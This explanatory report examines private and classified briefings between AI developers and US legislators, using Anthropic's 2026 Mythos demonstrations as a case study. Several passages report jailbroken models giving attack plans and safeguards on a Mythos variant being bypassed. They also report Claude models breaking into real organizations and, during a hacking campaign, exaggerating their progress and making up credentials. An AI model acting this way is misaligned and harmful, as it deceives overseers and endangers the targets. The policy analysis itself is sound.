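# Classified and confidential briefings between AI developers and legislators

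## What private briefings are and which rules govern them

AI developers sometimes show legislators models, test results and warnings that the public has not seen. In the United States, they do this in ordinary committee rooms closed to the press, in guarded rooms built for classified information, and in writing. The setting largely determines who may attend and what can happen to someone who lies or leaks.

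On May 13, 2026, executives from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills that the company had held back from general release. Members watched it find and reason through weaknesses in software. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) relies on a committee aide, who asked for anonymity, and a second unnamed person. Neither told reporters which software the model examined or how often it failed.

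This was a closed-door briefing, which excludes the press and public but need not involve classified information. It probably involved none, since committee Democrats were still asking for a classified session with Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Some closed-door briefings are for staff, such as the one in April 2026 where OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same committee's aides on their new cyber-capable models, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Others are given by someone other than a developer. That same month, a Department of Homeland Security research center showed members "jailbroken" AI, meaning models without their safety restrictions, and the committee publicized the session afterwards in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken'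 AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

A classified briefing conveys information that the government has formally restricted on national security grounds, and only authorized people may hear it. A confidential report is a document that a company submits to an official body and that the public cannot read. Its advantage over a meeting is that an official can keep the document and compare it with what happens later.

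Legislators can also learn about a model second-hand, from an agency that has examined it. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or another outsider examines a model before release. Intelligence agencies do related work. Government Executive reported that Gen. Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. One of them, Mark Warner, confirmed the meeting without giving details. Agencies mostly decide for themselves whether to share their findings with legislators. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models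 of their time). It also invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order's text does not require anyone to tell Congress the results.

### Reasons for privacy

The best argument for holding briefings in private is that some demonstrations are hazardous. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, anyone watching could exploit it before the software's maker repairs it. Axios reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it could find and exploit flaws quickly. The argument is strong for the details of an attack but much weaker for results such as the share of tests in which a model ignored its instructions, which a company could publish without helping attackers.

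Developers also have commercial reasons to hide trade secrets, including their training methods, unreleased products and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The White House order therefore offers them protection for intellectual property and limits on disclosure. In April 2026 the White House had also accused Beijing of copying American systems through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. What executives tell a committee has little bearing on that risk, which depends on who can use a model. Distillation takes a great many outputs, and an hour's demonstration would supply very few.

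The remaining reason is candor, since people say more when nobody is filming. A spokesperson for the House Homeland Security Committee said that it had closed a series of roundtables with AI companies "to allow for more substantive discussions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*, a summary of an Axios report. This is plausible, though only the people in the room could check it. According to the same summary, the companies were moving to send lower-level executives to testify, and their leaders would attend largely closed roundtables later. The arrangement therefore spared those leaders some public questioning, whether or not it improved the discussion.

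### Who can classify information

A company cannot classify anything, and the government cannot classify a company's secrets merely because they are dangerous. The governing text is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which stands in full on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. Section 1.1 sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

- An official with classification authority makes the decision. These officials are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing.
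- The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information about AI can fall within the categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. But the second condition excludes tests that a developer runs on its own model, on its own computers and for its own purposes, however alarming the results.

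A developer can still end up holding classified information. If it works under a government contract or grant and produces something it believes needs classification, the order requires it to protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide. The government can also classify what its own testers learn about a private model, because it produced those findings. So if the NSA and a developer run much the same test and get much the same result, the developer can announce its result, but an NSA official could lose their job for disclosing the agency's.

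The order also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. On paper, an agency could not classify a bad test result as a favor to the company that made the model. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Officials who already hold the information may challenge its classification status and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders may request a declassification review, but they have to know roughly what to ask for.

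Two bodies of law do apply to private information. The first is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, to which the order leaves "Restricted Data" on nuclear weapons and materials. On the usual reading of that act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it. A developer whose safety tests elicited such information from a model could therefore hold restricted material even without a government contract. The second is patent law, under which the government may order an applicant to keep even a purely private invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. That power depends on a patent application, so it does not cover methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets instead of filing for a patent.

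### Who may listen, and what they may repeat

Under Executive Order 13526, a person ordinarily needs three things to access classified information: an agency's finding that the person is eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know". Members of Congress do not need the eligibility finding, which for everyone else means a security clearance. *Security Clearance Process* (2023), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that the Constitution sets the qualifications for members' office and no agency can add to them. The order defines need to know as a determination made within the executive branch, so in practice executive branch officials have a large say in which members receive which information.

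Congressional staff do need clearances, and the number is limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member may have no more than two cleared aides, and those aides cannot have access to the compartmented material that covers intelligence sources and methods. Senators may also have two, plus one more if they sit on certain committees such as Armed Services, and party leaders can waive the Senate limit. Committee chairs decide which committee posts require a clearance. The House Intelligence Committee can bar visiting House members from bringing an aide or taking notes at its sessions.

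*A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that members rely on staff to sift information for them, but those staff often lack the clearance to see it. The shortage of cleared staff seems likely to matter more for AI than for most subjects. A member can form a view about a troop deployment unaided, but judging whether a test of a model's hacking skill was fair is harder, and the one aide who could do it may lack the clearance to attend the briefing.

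Both chambers also restrict where classified information can be handled. The House allows Top Secret and special access material only in a certified secure facility. Special access material belongs to programs with tighter secrecy than ordinary classification. The Senate prohibits discussing anything above Secret in a personal office. These restrictions don't apply to unclassified closed-door briefings, which is one reason companies and committees can arrange them quickly.

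The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects some of what members say after a briefing. It provides that they "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in their chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) shows that courts have read this to protect "legislative acts" generally, including speaking on the floor or in committee, voting, writing committee reports and gathering facts for legislation, but not press releases, newsletters or speeches outside Congress. In the leading case, *Gravel v. United States* (1972), Senator Mike Gravel had disclosed parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the whole study into the record. The Supreme Court held that nobody could make Gravel answer for the hearing, but that the Clause did not cover an alleged arrangement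 to have a private publisher print the same papers. Aides have the same protection for acts that the Clause would protect if the member had done them.

So a member can read a classified test result aloud in committee without risking prosecution, but can be prosecuted for giving it to a reporter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause* notes that members remain accountable to their chamber and to voters even where the immunity is absolute. Every House member takes an oath not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow, and the House Ethics Committee may investigate leaks of intelligence-related information. Senators take no such oath, but the Senate's ethics committee can investigate disclosures of intelligence information from the Senate Intelligence Committee. Staff who leak can be reprimanded or lose their clearance or job.

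Those penalties apply to classified information. The House oath does not apply to a closed-door briefing with nothing classified in it, so members keep quiet out of courtesy, because they promised to, or because they want the company to come back. Judging by the May demonstration, these reasons can be enough, since the aide would describe the session only anonymously even though it was unclassified.

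### Whether a false statement is a crime

Perjury requires an oath, and companies do not normally take one before a demonstration. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, the general false-statement statute, needs no oath and might apply instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a prosecutor must show that the speaker knowingly and willfully made a false statement and that the statement was material. A statement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the body that heard it, whether or not it did. The usual maximum is five years in prison, and courts have convicted corporations as well as individuals.

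Section 1001, though, covers only some statements to Congress, and lawmakers limited it deliberately. In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that the statute did not cover statements to courts, and most lower courts concluded that it no longer covered statements to Congress either. Congress restored the coverage in the False Statements Accountability Act of 1996, but only partly for the legislative branch. Under subsection (c), the statute applies there only to administrative matters, which include payment claims and any document that the law requires someone to submit to Congress, and to "any investigation or review" that a committee or office conducts under its authority and consistently with the rules of its chamber. *Lying to Congress* (Wallace, 1998) attributes the limit to warnings from witnesses at a hearing on the bill that a broader law would frighten people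 out of giving Congress information.

The statute's text alone might be broad enough to count an informal model demonstration as a "review", but Bill McCollum, the representative who wrote the exception, read it more narrowly. He told the House that a review is ordinarily something a committee chair initiates as part of oversight or enforcement, and that the phrase does not include "routine fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff". On that reading, the April 2026 briefing of committee aides appears to fall outside the statute. The May demonstration is harder to classify. Members attended, the committee oversees federal cybersecurity, and the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee was planning a hearing on the same model, but a company showing its product to interested members closely resembles fact gathering. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual,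 *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, paraphrases the exception as covering congressional "investigations" and omits the word "review", which suggests that prosecutors would not be eager to test whether a demonstration counts as one.

Making a false statement in private is no defense under section 1001. Roger Stone, an adviser to Donald Trump, was convicted under that section in 2019 for what he told the House Intelligence Committee behind closed doors. But that committee had opened an investigation and kept a transcript. Without a transcript, a prosecutor would have to rely on the memories of the people present to prove what was said, and the members among them could probably invoke the Speech or Debate Clause and decline to testify. A chair who wants to be able to use the statute can address most of these problems beforehand by inviting the company in writing as part of a named review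 and having someone record what it says.

Section 1001 applies much more broadly to the executive branch, where it covers statements generally, oral or written, sworn or unsworn, as the U.S. Department of Justice manual notes. A developer that lies to a government tester about a model therefore runs a clearer legal risk than one that tells the same lie to the legislators who oversee the tester. Section 1001 also covers a legally required report to Congress more clearly than a demonstration, because subsection (c) expressly mentions such documents.

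Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. Section 1001 forbids concealing a material fact, but courts require proof that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company with no such duty does not violate this statute by truthfully demonstrating its model's successes and never mentioning the failures. According to Wallace, the 1996 act also clarified that the law against obstructing congressional inquiries covers anyone who, with an improper purpose, misleads a committee or withholds information. That offense, too, requires that an inquiry be under way.

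### Lobbying reports and the three risks

Some information about these contacts is public. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies that lobby file quarterly reports listing the subjects and bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the names of their lobbyists and an estimate of the money involved. A reader might learn from such a report that a developer lobbied the House on cybersecurity in the spring. The company does not have to report which members or aides it met, on what day, which model it showed them, or what it claimed. It also has to name only people who meet the act's definition of a lobbyist, which excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying, and so would usually exclude an engineer who flies in to run a demonstration.

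Legislators in a private briefing thus depend on a speaker who knows far more than they do and whom few people can check. This is called information asymmetry, a situation in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. It is common (patients have it with surgeons), and a briefing is supposed to reduce it. But the company decides how much legislators learn and which conclusion those facts support. This allows selective disclosure, in which the party that benefits chooses which facts to reveal and which to withhold. A developer that wants federal customers might show its model repairing software and leave out the runs in which it broke things. The same developer might show those alarming runs if it wanted strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Every statement in either presentation could be true. Economists have built formal models of when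 a listener should still trust a speaker who selects facts this way.

Regulatory capture, in which public rules or officials come to serve the interests of the industry they are meant to govern, is slower and much harder to prove. It can happen without bribery or deception, because a legislator who learns about AI mainly from AI companies may come to share their sense of which problems are urgent and which remedies are unreasonable. But agreement with a company is poor evidence of capture, because the company may be right. A flaw that its model finds in a water utility's software exists whether or not the company profits from pointing it out. To distinguish capture from justified agreement, a legislator needs a second source with access to the same results, such as a government tester or an independent critic, and a company's private demonstration doesn't have to include one.

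## The House Homeland Security Committee and Anthropic's Mythos

The committee's dealings with Anthropic began in public. On November 26, 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify at a hearing on December 17. Three Republicans signed the letter: Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the full committee, and Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, who chair two of its subcommittees. They wanted to discuss a hacking campaign that Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier, in which a Chinese state-backed group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

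Nearly everything the chairmen wrote about the campaign came from Anthropic. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite the company's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article on the same events. But the report was public, so outside experts could scrutinize it, and Anthropic disclosed some of Claude's failures in it. Claude had at times exaggerated its progress or made up credentials. The chairmen mentioned those failures in their letter, but nobody reporters quoted about the company's later private demonstration mentioned any failures.

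Amodei did not testify. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Google sent a vice president, Royal Hansen. Both choices were consistent with the committee's letters, which its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) had described as asking for "representatives" of each company. Graham told members that capable state hackers would now seek out these models, and urged companies and the government to share intelligence about threats as they arise. A specialist like Graham can probably answer technical questions better than a chief executive, but is less able to make promises for the company.

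By March 2026 this substitution had become expected, and the companies' leaders attended the largely closed roundtables instead. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, met the committee privately that month, and little of the conversation seems to have become public. Axios later reported that Garbarino was discussing the roundtables with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican working on a federal framework for AI, so what executives said in private could influence legislation. Without a public record of the meetings, outsiders can't tell which company asked for what.

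### Two kinds of briefing in one week

On April 22, 2026, the committee and a Department of Homeland Security research center invited all House members to the closed-door session with jailbroken models. The center, NCITE, studies how terrorists use new technology. Most of what the public knows about the session comes from a Politico story, available through the committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

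Members and staff could question the models directly. The researchers used a variety of American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. They also gave reporters some of their research, including a comparison in which they asked an ordinary model and one with its refusal mechanism disabled to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions.

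That comparison is more useful than a frightening answer alone because it shows the audience what the safeguards did. But outsiders could not repeat the test without knowing which models the researchers used, and Politico's story includes no measure of how much the answers added to what a determined person could find with a search engine. NCITE also has a professional interest in terrorist misuse, so its examples are not a fair sample of what people do with AI.

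Members spoke to reporters on the record afterward. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said the models were very powerful and needed guardrails. Ogles was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools. Garbarino said he had asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds, and that question came up again in June.

OpenAI and Anthropic held their staff briefings a day later, in separate sessions. According to Axios, the sessions covered what the companies' new models meant for critical infrastructure, as well as the White House memo about Chinese copying of American AI. OpenAI said it had given several such briefings to House and Senate committees that week, and one to the White House. Anthropic described its own as part of regular contact with congressional staff. Neither company said much more publicly.

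The committee aide who told Axios about the two briefings called them classified, but a company cannot classify its own test results. The discussion may have drawn on government information, such as intelligence behind the White House memo or an agency's experience with the models, or the aide may have used "classified" loosely. CyberScoop later referred only to a recent "closed briefing" with the two companies. If the briefings were classified, a few cleared staff heard things in April that the members they work for had not.

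### The demonstration of May 13

Anthropic brought Mythos to the committee on May 13 in a session closed to the public. Graham led the session with Josh Tilstra of the company's national security policy team, according to The Hill, as relayed by CyberScoop. Graham had testified publicly in December.

Several of the members most responsible for the subject missed the briefing. Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, both told CyberScoop they could not attend. Delia Ramirez, the top Democrat on that subcommittee, had other commitments, and her office said staff would brief her. Ogles and Ramirez led a public hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity three weeks later. They may have attended one of the further sessions Anthropic was planning for lawmakers the week of the briefing, but press accounts do not list who attended those.

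Members spoke more openly about the demonstration than the anonymous committee aide did. *New era of cyber threats*, a Politico story (Nickel and Miller, 2026), quotes Lou Correa, a California Democrat, as saying that Anthropic had used Mythos to show "how to break into my bank account". Correa said the model analyzed weaknesses in code and "would be able to" use them to get in and steal everything. Garbarino said the company also showed members how to use the model for defense. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, issued a statement about "a new era of cyber threats". Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

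So the public learned about the demonstration in fragments, from people who had attended it. The coverage left out how often the model failed, whether a person had helped it, and how closely the target resembled a real bank's systems. Anthropic surely knew these details, and some members may have heard them, but readers could not tell whether the demonstration showed a typical run or the best of many attempts.

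The same problem affected the April session to a degree, but NCITE's researchers had let members choose some of the questions, which made the demonstration harder to rehearse. They had also given reporters something to examine and had shown what happened with and without safeguards. Most importantly, they weren't selling any of the models, whereas Anthropic was presenting its own product as both the danger and part of the remedy. A company can do that honestly, but its audience has reason to ask what someone else would have shown them.

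The two sessions also led members toward different policies. After April 22, they talked about guardrails and dangerous tools in the wrong hands. After May 13, Garbarino said it would be "great" to use Mythos in government. These positions are compatible, since the first session covered models without safeguards and the second a restricted model that could repair software as well as attack it. Still, the difference illustrates the risk of relying on a single demonstration, because whoever chooses the example strongly influences which remedy seems obvious.

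Committee Democrats were still requesting a classified session, which could have covered what the National Security Agency had learned from using the model, but members would have faced more risk in repeating what they heard. Three of the four people who described the May demonstration in any detail could do so freely only because it was unclassified. None of the later coverage of the committee's work on Mythos reports whether the Democrats got their session.

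### What Anthropic wanted from Washington

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept uses of Claude that the company opposed, and when Anthropic declined, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, according to a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institute. CyberScoop called the designation a blacklist. By the time of the demonstration, the two sides were in court over the designation, but the Defense Department acknowledged using Mythos to find weaknesses in software.

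In June, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, described the dispute to the subcommittee as a contract negotiation in which the government insisted on having the technology available for mass surveillance of Americans. He said the company did not want to do this, "or claims not to", according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Guariglia was most worried that Congress had set no rule, which left the question to whichever side could hold out longer.

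Anthropic also wanted more organizations to have Mythos, and in April it was working with federal agencies on access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some agencies were using the model while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials had asked Anthropic not to expand access further, apparently because they feared that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people. Anthropic's leaders had argued publicly for more than a year that the United States should restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

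Attendees' takeaways match this list fairly well. The anonymous aide stressed the urgency of getting the best American models to civilian cyber defenders. Garbarino told Politico that lawmakers were pushing for CISA to have Mythos. A second attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties had focused on preserving America's edge in computing power, and Government Executive reported that they discussed keeping advanced chips from China. Members also asked whether the Pentagon's designation was hindering agencies' use of the company's models. In the press accounts, no member called for the Pentagon to lift the designation.

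Several of the members already held these views before the demonstration, so Anthropic was mostly making its case to people who agreed. In November 2025, Garbarino had told Bloomberg that human effort alone could not stop attackers who used AI, so defenders would need AI too. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said at the June hearing that he had been asking cybersecurity experts for over a year whether selling advanced chips to China was a good idea, and that none had said yes. The demonstration may have made CISA's access, a fairly new question, feel more urgent to members, but I would need to know their views from the day before to say how much.

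A harsher view is that Anthropic was advertising. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), a column in the Washington Examiner, reported one specialist's opinion that the company's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". The company did gain from a reputation for building something formidable and handling it responsibly. But people outside the committee room could check much of what it said about the model's abilities. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, that let attackers take over a server. Jack Cable, a security executive who used to work at CISA, testified in June that such models "aren't just hype" and that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, only 6 percent of which had fixes.

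Other witnesses at that hearing made Mythos sound less exceptional without denying the danger. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed group that includes Anthropic, said that Mythos's capabilities matched forecasts from more than a year earlier. Sandra Joyce of Google testified that criminals were already writing working attacks with weaker models. Joyce works for a competitor of Anthropic, but committee members needed to hear this point, and Anthropic had little reason to emphasize it.

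### Garbarino's account in June

On June 26, Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, published an interview with Garbarino about what he had seen. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), the chairman said, "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary." Garbarino recalled that Anthropic had told Mythos to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and that the model did so and then fixed the flaw.

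This sounds like the demonstration Correa described in May, except that Correa said the model would be able to steal the money and Garbarino said it did. The target was presumably a replica, since emptying real accounts would be a crime, but neither man is quoted as saying so. Garbarino also warned that someone at home could shut down a gas pipeline or put too much chlorine in a town's water. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Anthropic demonstrated either.

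Punchbowl paraphrased Garbarino as saying that "one unspecified model" produced a plan to kidnap a lawmaker in 30 seconds. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) presented this as part of Anthropic's demonstration. Yet in April Garbarino had told reporters about asking a jailbroken model about kidnapping a lawmaker at the Homeland Security researchers' session, and getting an answer in under three seconds. This was probably the same episode. If so, within about two months the reported time had grown tenfold and the answer had been attributed to a different company's model. Anthropic could have prevented this by publishing a description of what it showed, so secrecy did the company some harm as well.

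The chairman estimated that 95 percent of his colleagues did not understand what was happening in AI. He acknowledged the limits of his own knowledge too, saying of the right response, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is". He had more definite views on policy. The House Homeland Security Committee's website quotes him in favor of guardrails, government involvement in testing and a federal law that would override state AI laws. He did not want AI development to slow down.

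### Hearings, letters and bills

Ogles's subcommittee held its planned hearing on AI security on June 4. Joyce, Meserole, Cable and Guariglia testified under oath. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI testified. Ogles cited the committee's roundtables and briefings with leading laboratories as proof that it took the threat seriously. No member described the May demonstration or asked the witnesses to assess it, though all four were experts who could have questioned the company's presentation.

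Private information did surface in one exchange, when Magaziner said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they had used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses. He withheld their names to protect their confidentiality. He sensibly concluded that the country was lucky Anthropic had chosen to warn defenders first, and that it should make such vetting mandatory in case the next developer behaved worse. But his figure came from private conversations with the institutions that no other member could examine, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's briefing changed his mind.

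The most plausible effect of the demonstration is CISA's role in President Trump's executive order of June 2, issued less than three weeks later. According to Ogles, the order directs the agency to help other agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Members had asked for something close to this on May 13, and Garbarino was pleased to see CISA included. However, CISA's lack of access had been in the news since April, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos. No public account connects the committee's session to the order's text.

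The committee had no visible role in the administration's next move. In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a rival, found a way around the safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about it. By the end of that week the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, reported that the controls forced Anthropic to disable Mythos for all users for two weeks before the Commerce Department agreed to relax them. Even after a month of briefings, House members had to write to the administration for an explanation, according to a news report on Rep. Liccardo's official website.

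The roundtables' influence on bills is harder to judge. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, unveiled a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on the day of the June hearing. Garbarino supported it and had talked with Obernolte about the roundtables, which makes some influence plausible. But companies had other private channels to Congress. Sludge (2026) found that a nonprofit tied to the technology industry had flown a dozen congressional staffers to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. The staffers returned four days before the draft appeared. Nobody has traced a provision of the draft to Anthropic's demonstration, and doing so may be impossible with so many companies talking to the same offices.

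Members' letters over the following months mostly responded to public events. One on Rep. Latta's website, about coordinating repairs when AI finds software flaws, cites press reports and the announcement of "Mythos-level systems". Another, from Rep. Casar's office, followed Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, before the demonstration. Anthropic may not have known about it by May 13, and no attendee is on record as having heard of it. Members had watched Mythos break into a target that Anthropic chose, but they learned only in the summer that the company's models had also broken into systems nobody had selected as targets.

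In September the committee published a 103-page report for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Newsday's Billy House (2026), in *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, quotes its warnings that AI speeds up the search for software flaws and lets unskilled attackers attempt more. The warnings fit what members saw in the spring, but they also fit the public testimony and much of the news coverage. Thompson replied that the administration was cutting CISA and wanted to remove another 900 positions. If members were convinced in May that the agency needed the best models, they had still not prevented cuts to the staff who would use them.

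By December, publicly reported events had increased the pressure on AI companies. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). They were reacting to a series of break-ins by AI agents and to a midterm election in which voters' anger about AI was prominent. Republicans on the panel first wanted to see where existing laws fell short. The Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled its own hearing on frontier AI for December 10, almost a year after Graham testified. The witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* includes two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, but no developer of frontier models.

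## What members can say after a classified briefing

Anthropic's demonstration in May was apparently unclassified, so the House members who watched it could describe it to reporters. Senator Mark Warner had learned about a more sensitive test of the same model. Gen. Joshua Rudd of the NSA had briefed him and Tom Cotton, his fellow leader on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but in mid-May Warner gave no details of the briefing, according to Government Executive.

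Warner, a Virginia Democrat, went much further about four weeks later. At an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He gave Rudd as his source, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Warner was arguing that developers should have to submit cutting-edge models for testing before release. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* pointed out this context, which many people had missed.

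Nobody has said publicly whether Rudd agreed to let Warner repeat this. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, even without permission, but an annoyed agency could tell Warner less next time.

The Economist quoted the remark accurately on June 14, in a story that Tom's Hardware later said had drawn little notice. Social media users then shared the quote without explaining that it concerned a test, and some readers thought an AI had attacked the NSA. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* also changed the setting, placing the remark at the Intelligence Committee.

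On June 12, the day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its newest models. Tom's Hardware presented the NSA test as helping to explain the order, but the reported trigger was a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. The test may have made officials quicker to act, though no one outside the government can tell.

### Which parts of the claim outsiders could check

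Ten days after the hearing, no agency had confirmed Warner's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder version. The official said intelligence agencies had used Mythos to attack their own classified systems in a red-team exercise, a test meant to find weak points, and that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

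*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes that a model can find a weakness quickly without being able to exploit it as quickly, and that the official claimed only that Mythos had found some weaknesses. Finding a flaw can be far from breaking in, which means turning the flaw into a working attack and gaining access that the attacker should not have. A flaw might only let an attacker crash one program, or another defense might make it useless. Rudd may have told Warner that Mythos broke in, or Warner may have shortened a more careful statement. Cotton and the testers could presumably say which.

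The public has two accounts that agree on the test and the hours. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both accounts probably rely on information from the same agencies.

Nobody has disclosed how many systems the testers tried, so "almost all" is nearly impossible to interpret. IBTimes UK took it to mean almost all the systems on which the agencies had tested the model, while Security Affairs took it to mean almost all those that the NSA and Cyber Command manage. On the first reading, the phrase could refer to nine out of ten systems that someone picked for the exercise.

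The model's starting position also matters. Agencies normally keep classified networks off the public internet, so the testers probably put Mythos inside the network or gave it a route in. A foreign attacker would have to find a way in first. One model's result means little without a comparison, such as how a skilled human team or a rival model did against the same systems in the same time.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration asking it to lift the June 12 order. Without drawing on the NSA's test, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

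The signatories wanted access restored, so they had a reason to make Mythos sound ordinary. But they also used such tools professionally, and both they and Warner could be right. If several models can find vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours, there is less reason to single out Anthropic and more reason to test every frontier model, as Warner argues.

Warner's proposal didn't really need the stronger verb, either. The government would want to examine a model before release even if it only *found* flaws in classified systems that quickly. But a senator who wanted to ban the model outright, or to decide how much to spend on repairs, would need to know which version was true. A briefed member can assert a conclusion in public but cannot defend it, even when it is correct. If a colleague on the Banking Committee had asked Warner how many systems the testers tried, he would have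 had to refuse to answer or disclose more than he already had.

### The TikTok briefings of 2024

Two years earlier, Congress had passed a major technology law based partly on secret evidence. On March 7, 2024, officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the House Energy and Commerce Committee a classified briefing on TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. The same day, the committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill that would bar the app from American app stores unless ByteDance sold it.

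The unanimous vote after the classified briefing is weak evidence that the secrets were damning. Members had worried publicly for years about Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the state, and on the morning of the vote TikTok urged its users to phone Congress, which swamped the offices of the members about to vote. Either could explain many of the votes.

Officials briefed the full House on March 12, and members disagreed afterward. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, told reporters that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok and that the same things happened on every social media platform. The House passed the bill the next day, 352 to 65. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, presumably knew as much about the intelligence as any member. He voted against the bill, objecting that democracies do not shut down media platforms. In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal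 and Marsha Blackburn found their own briefing so troubling that they asked the director of national intelligence to declassify the material and let TikTok's users judge for themselves.

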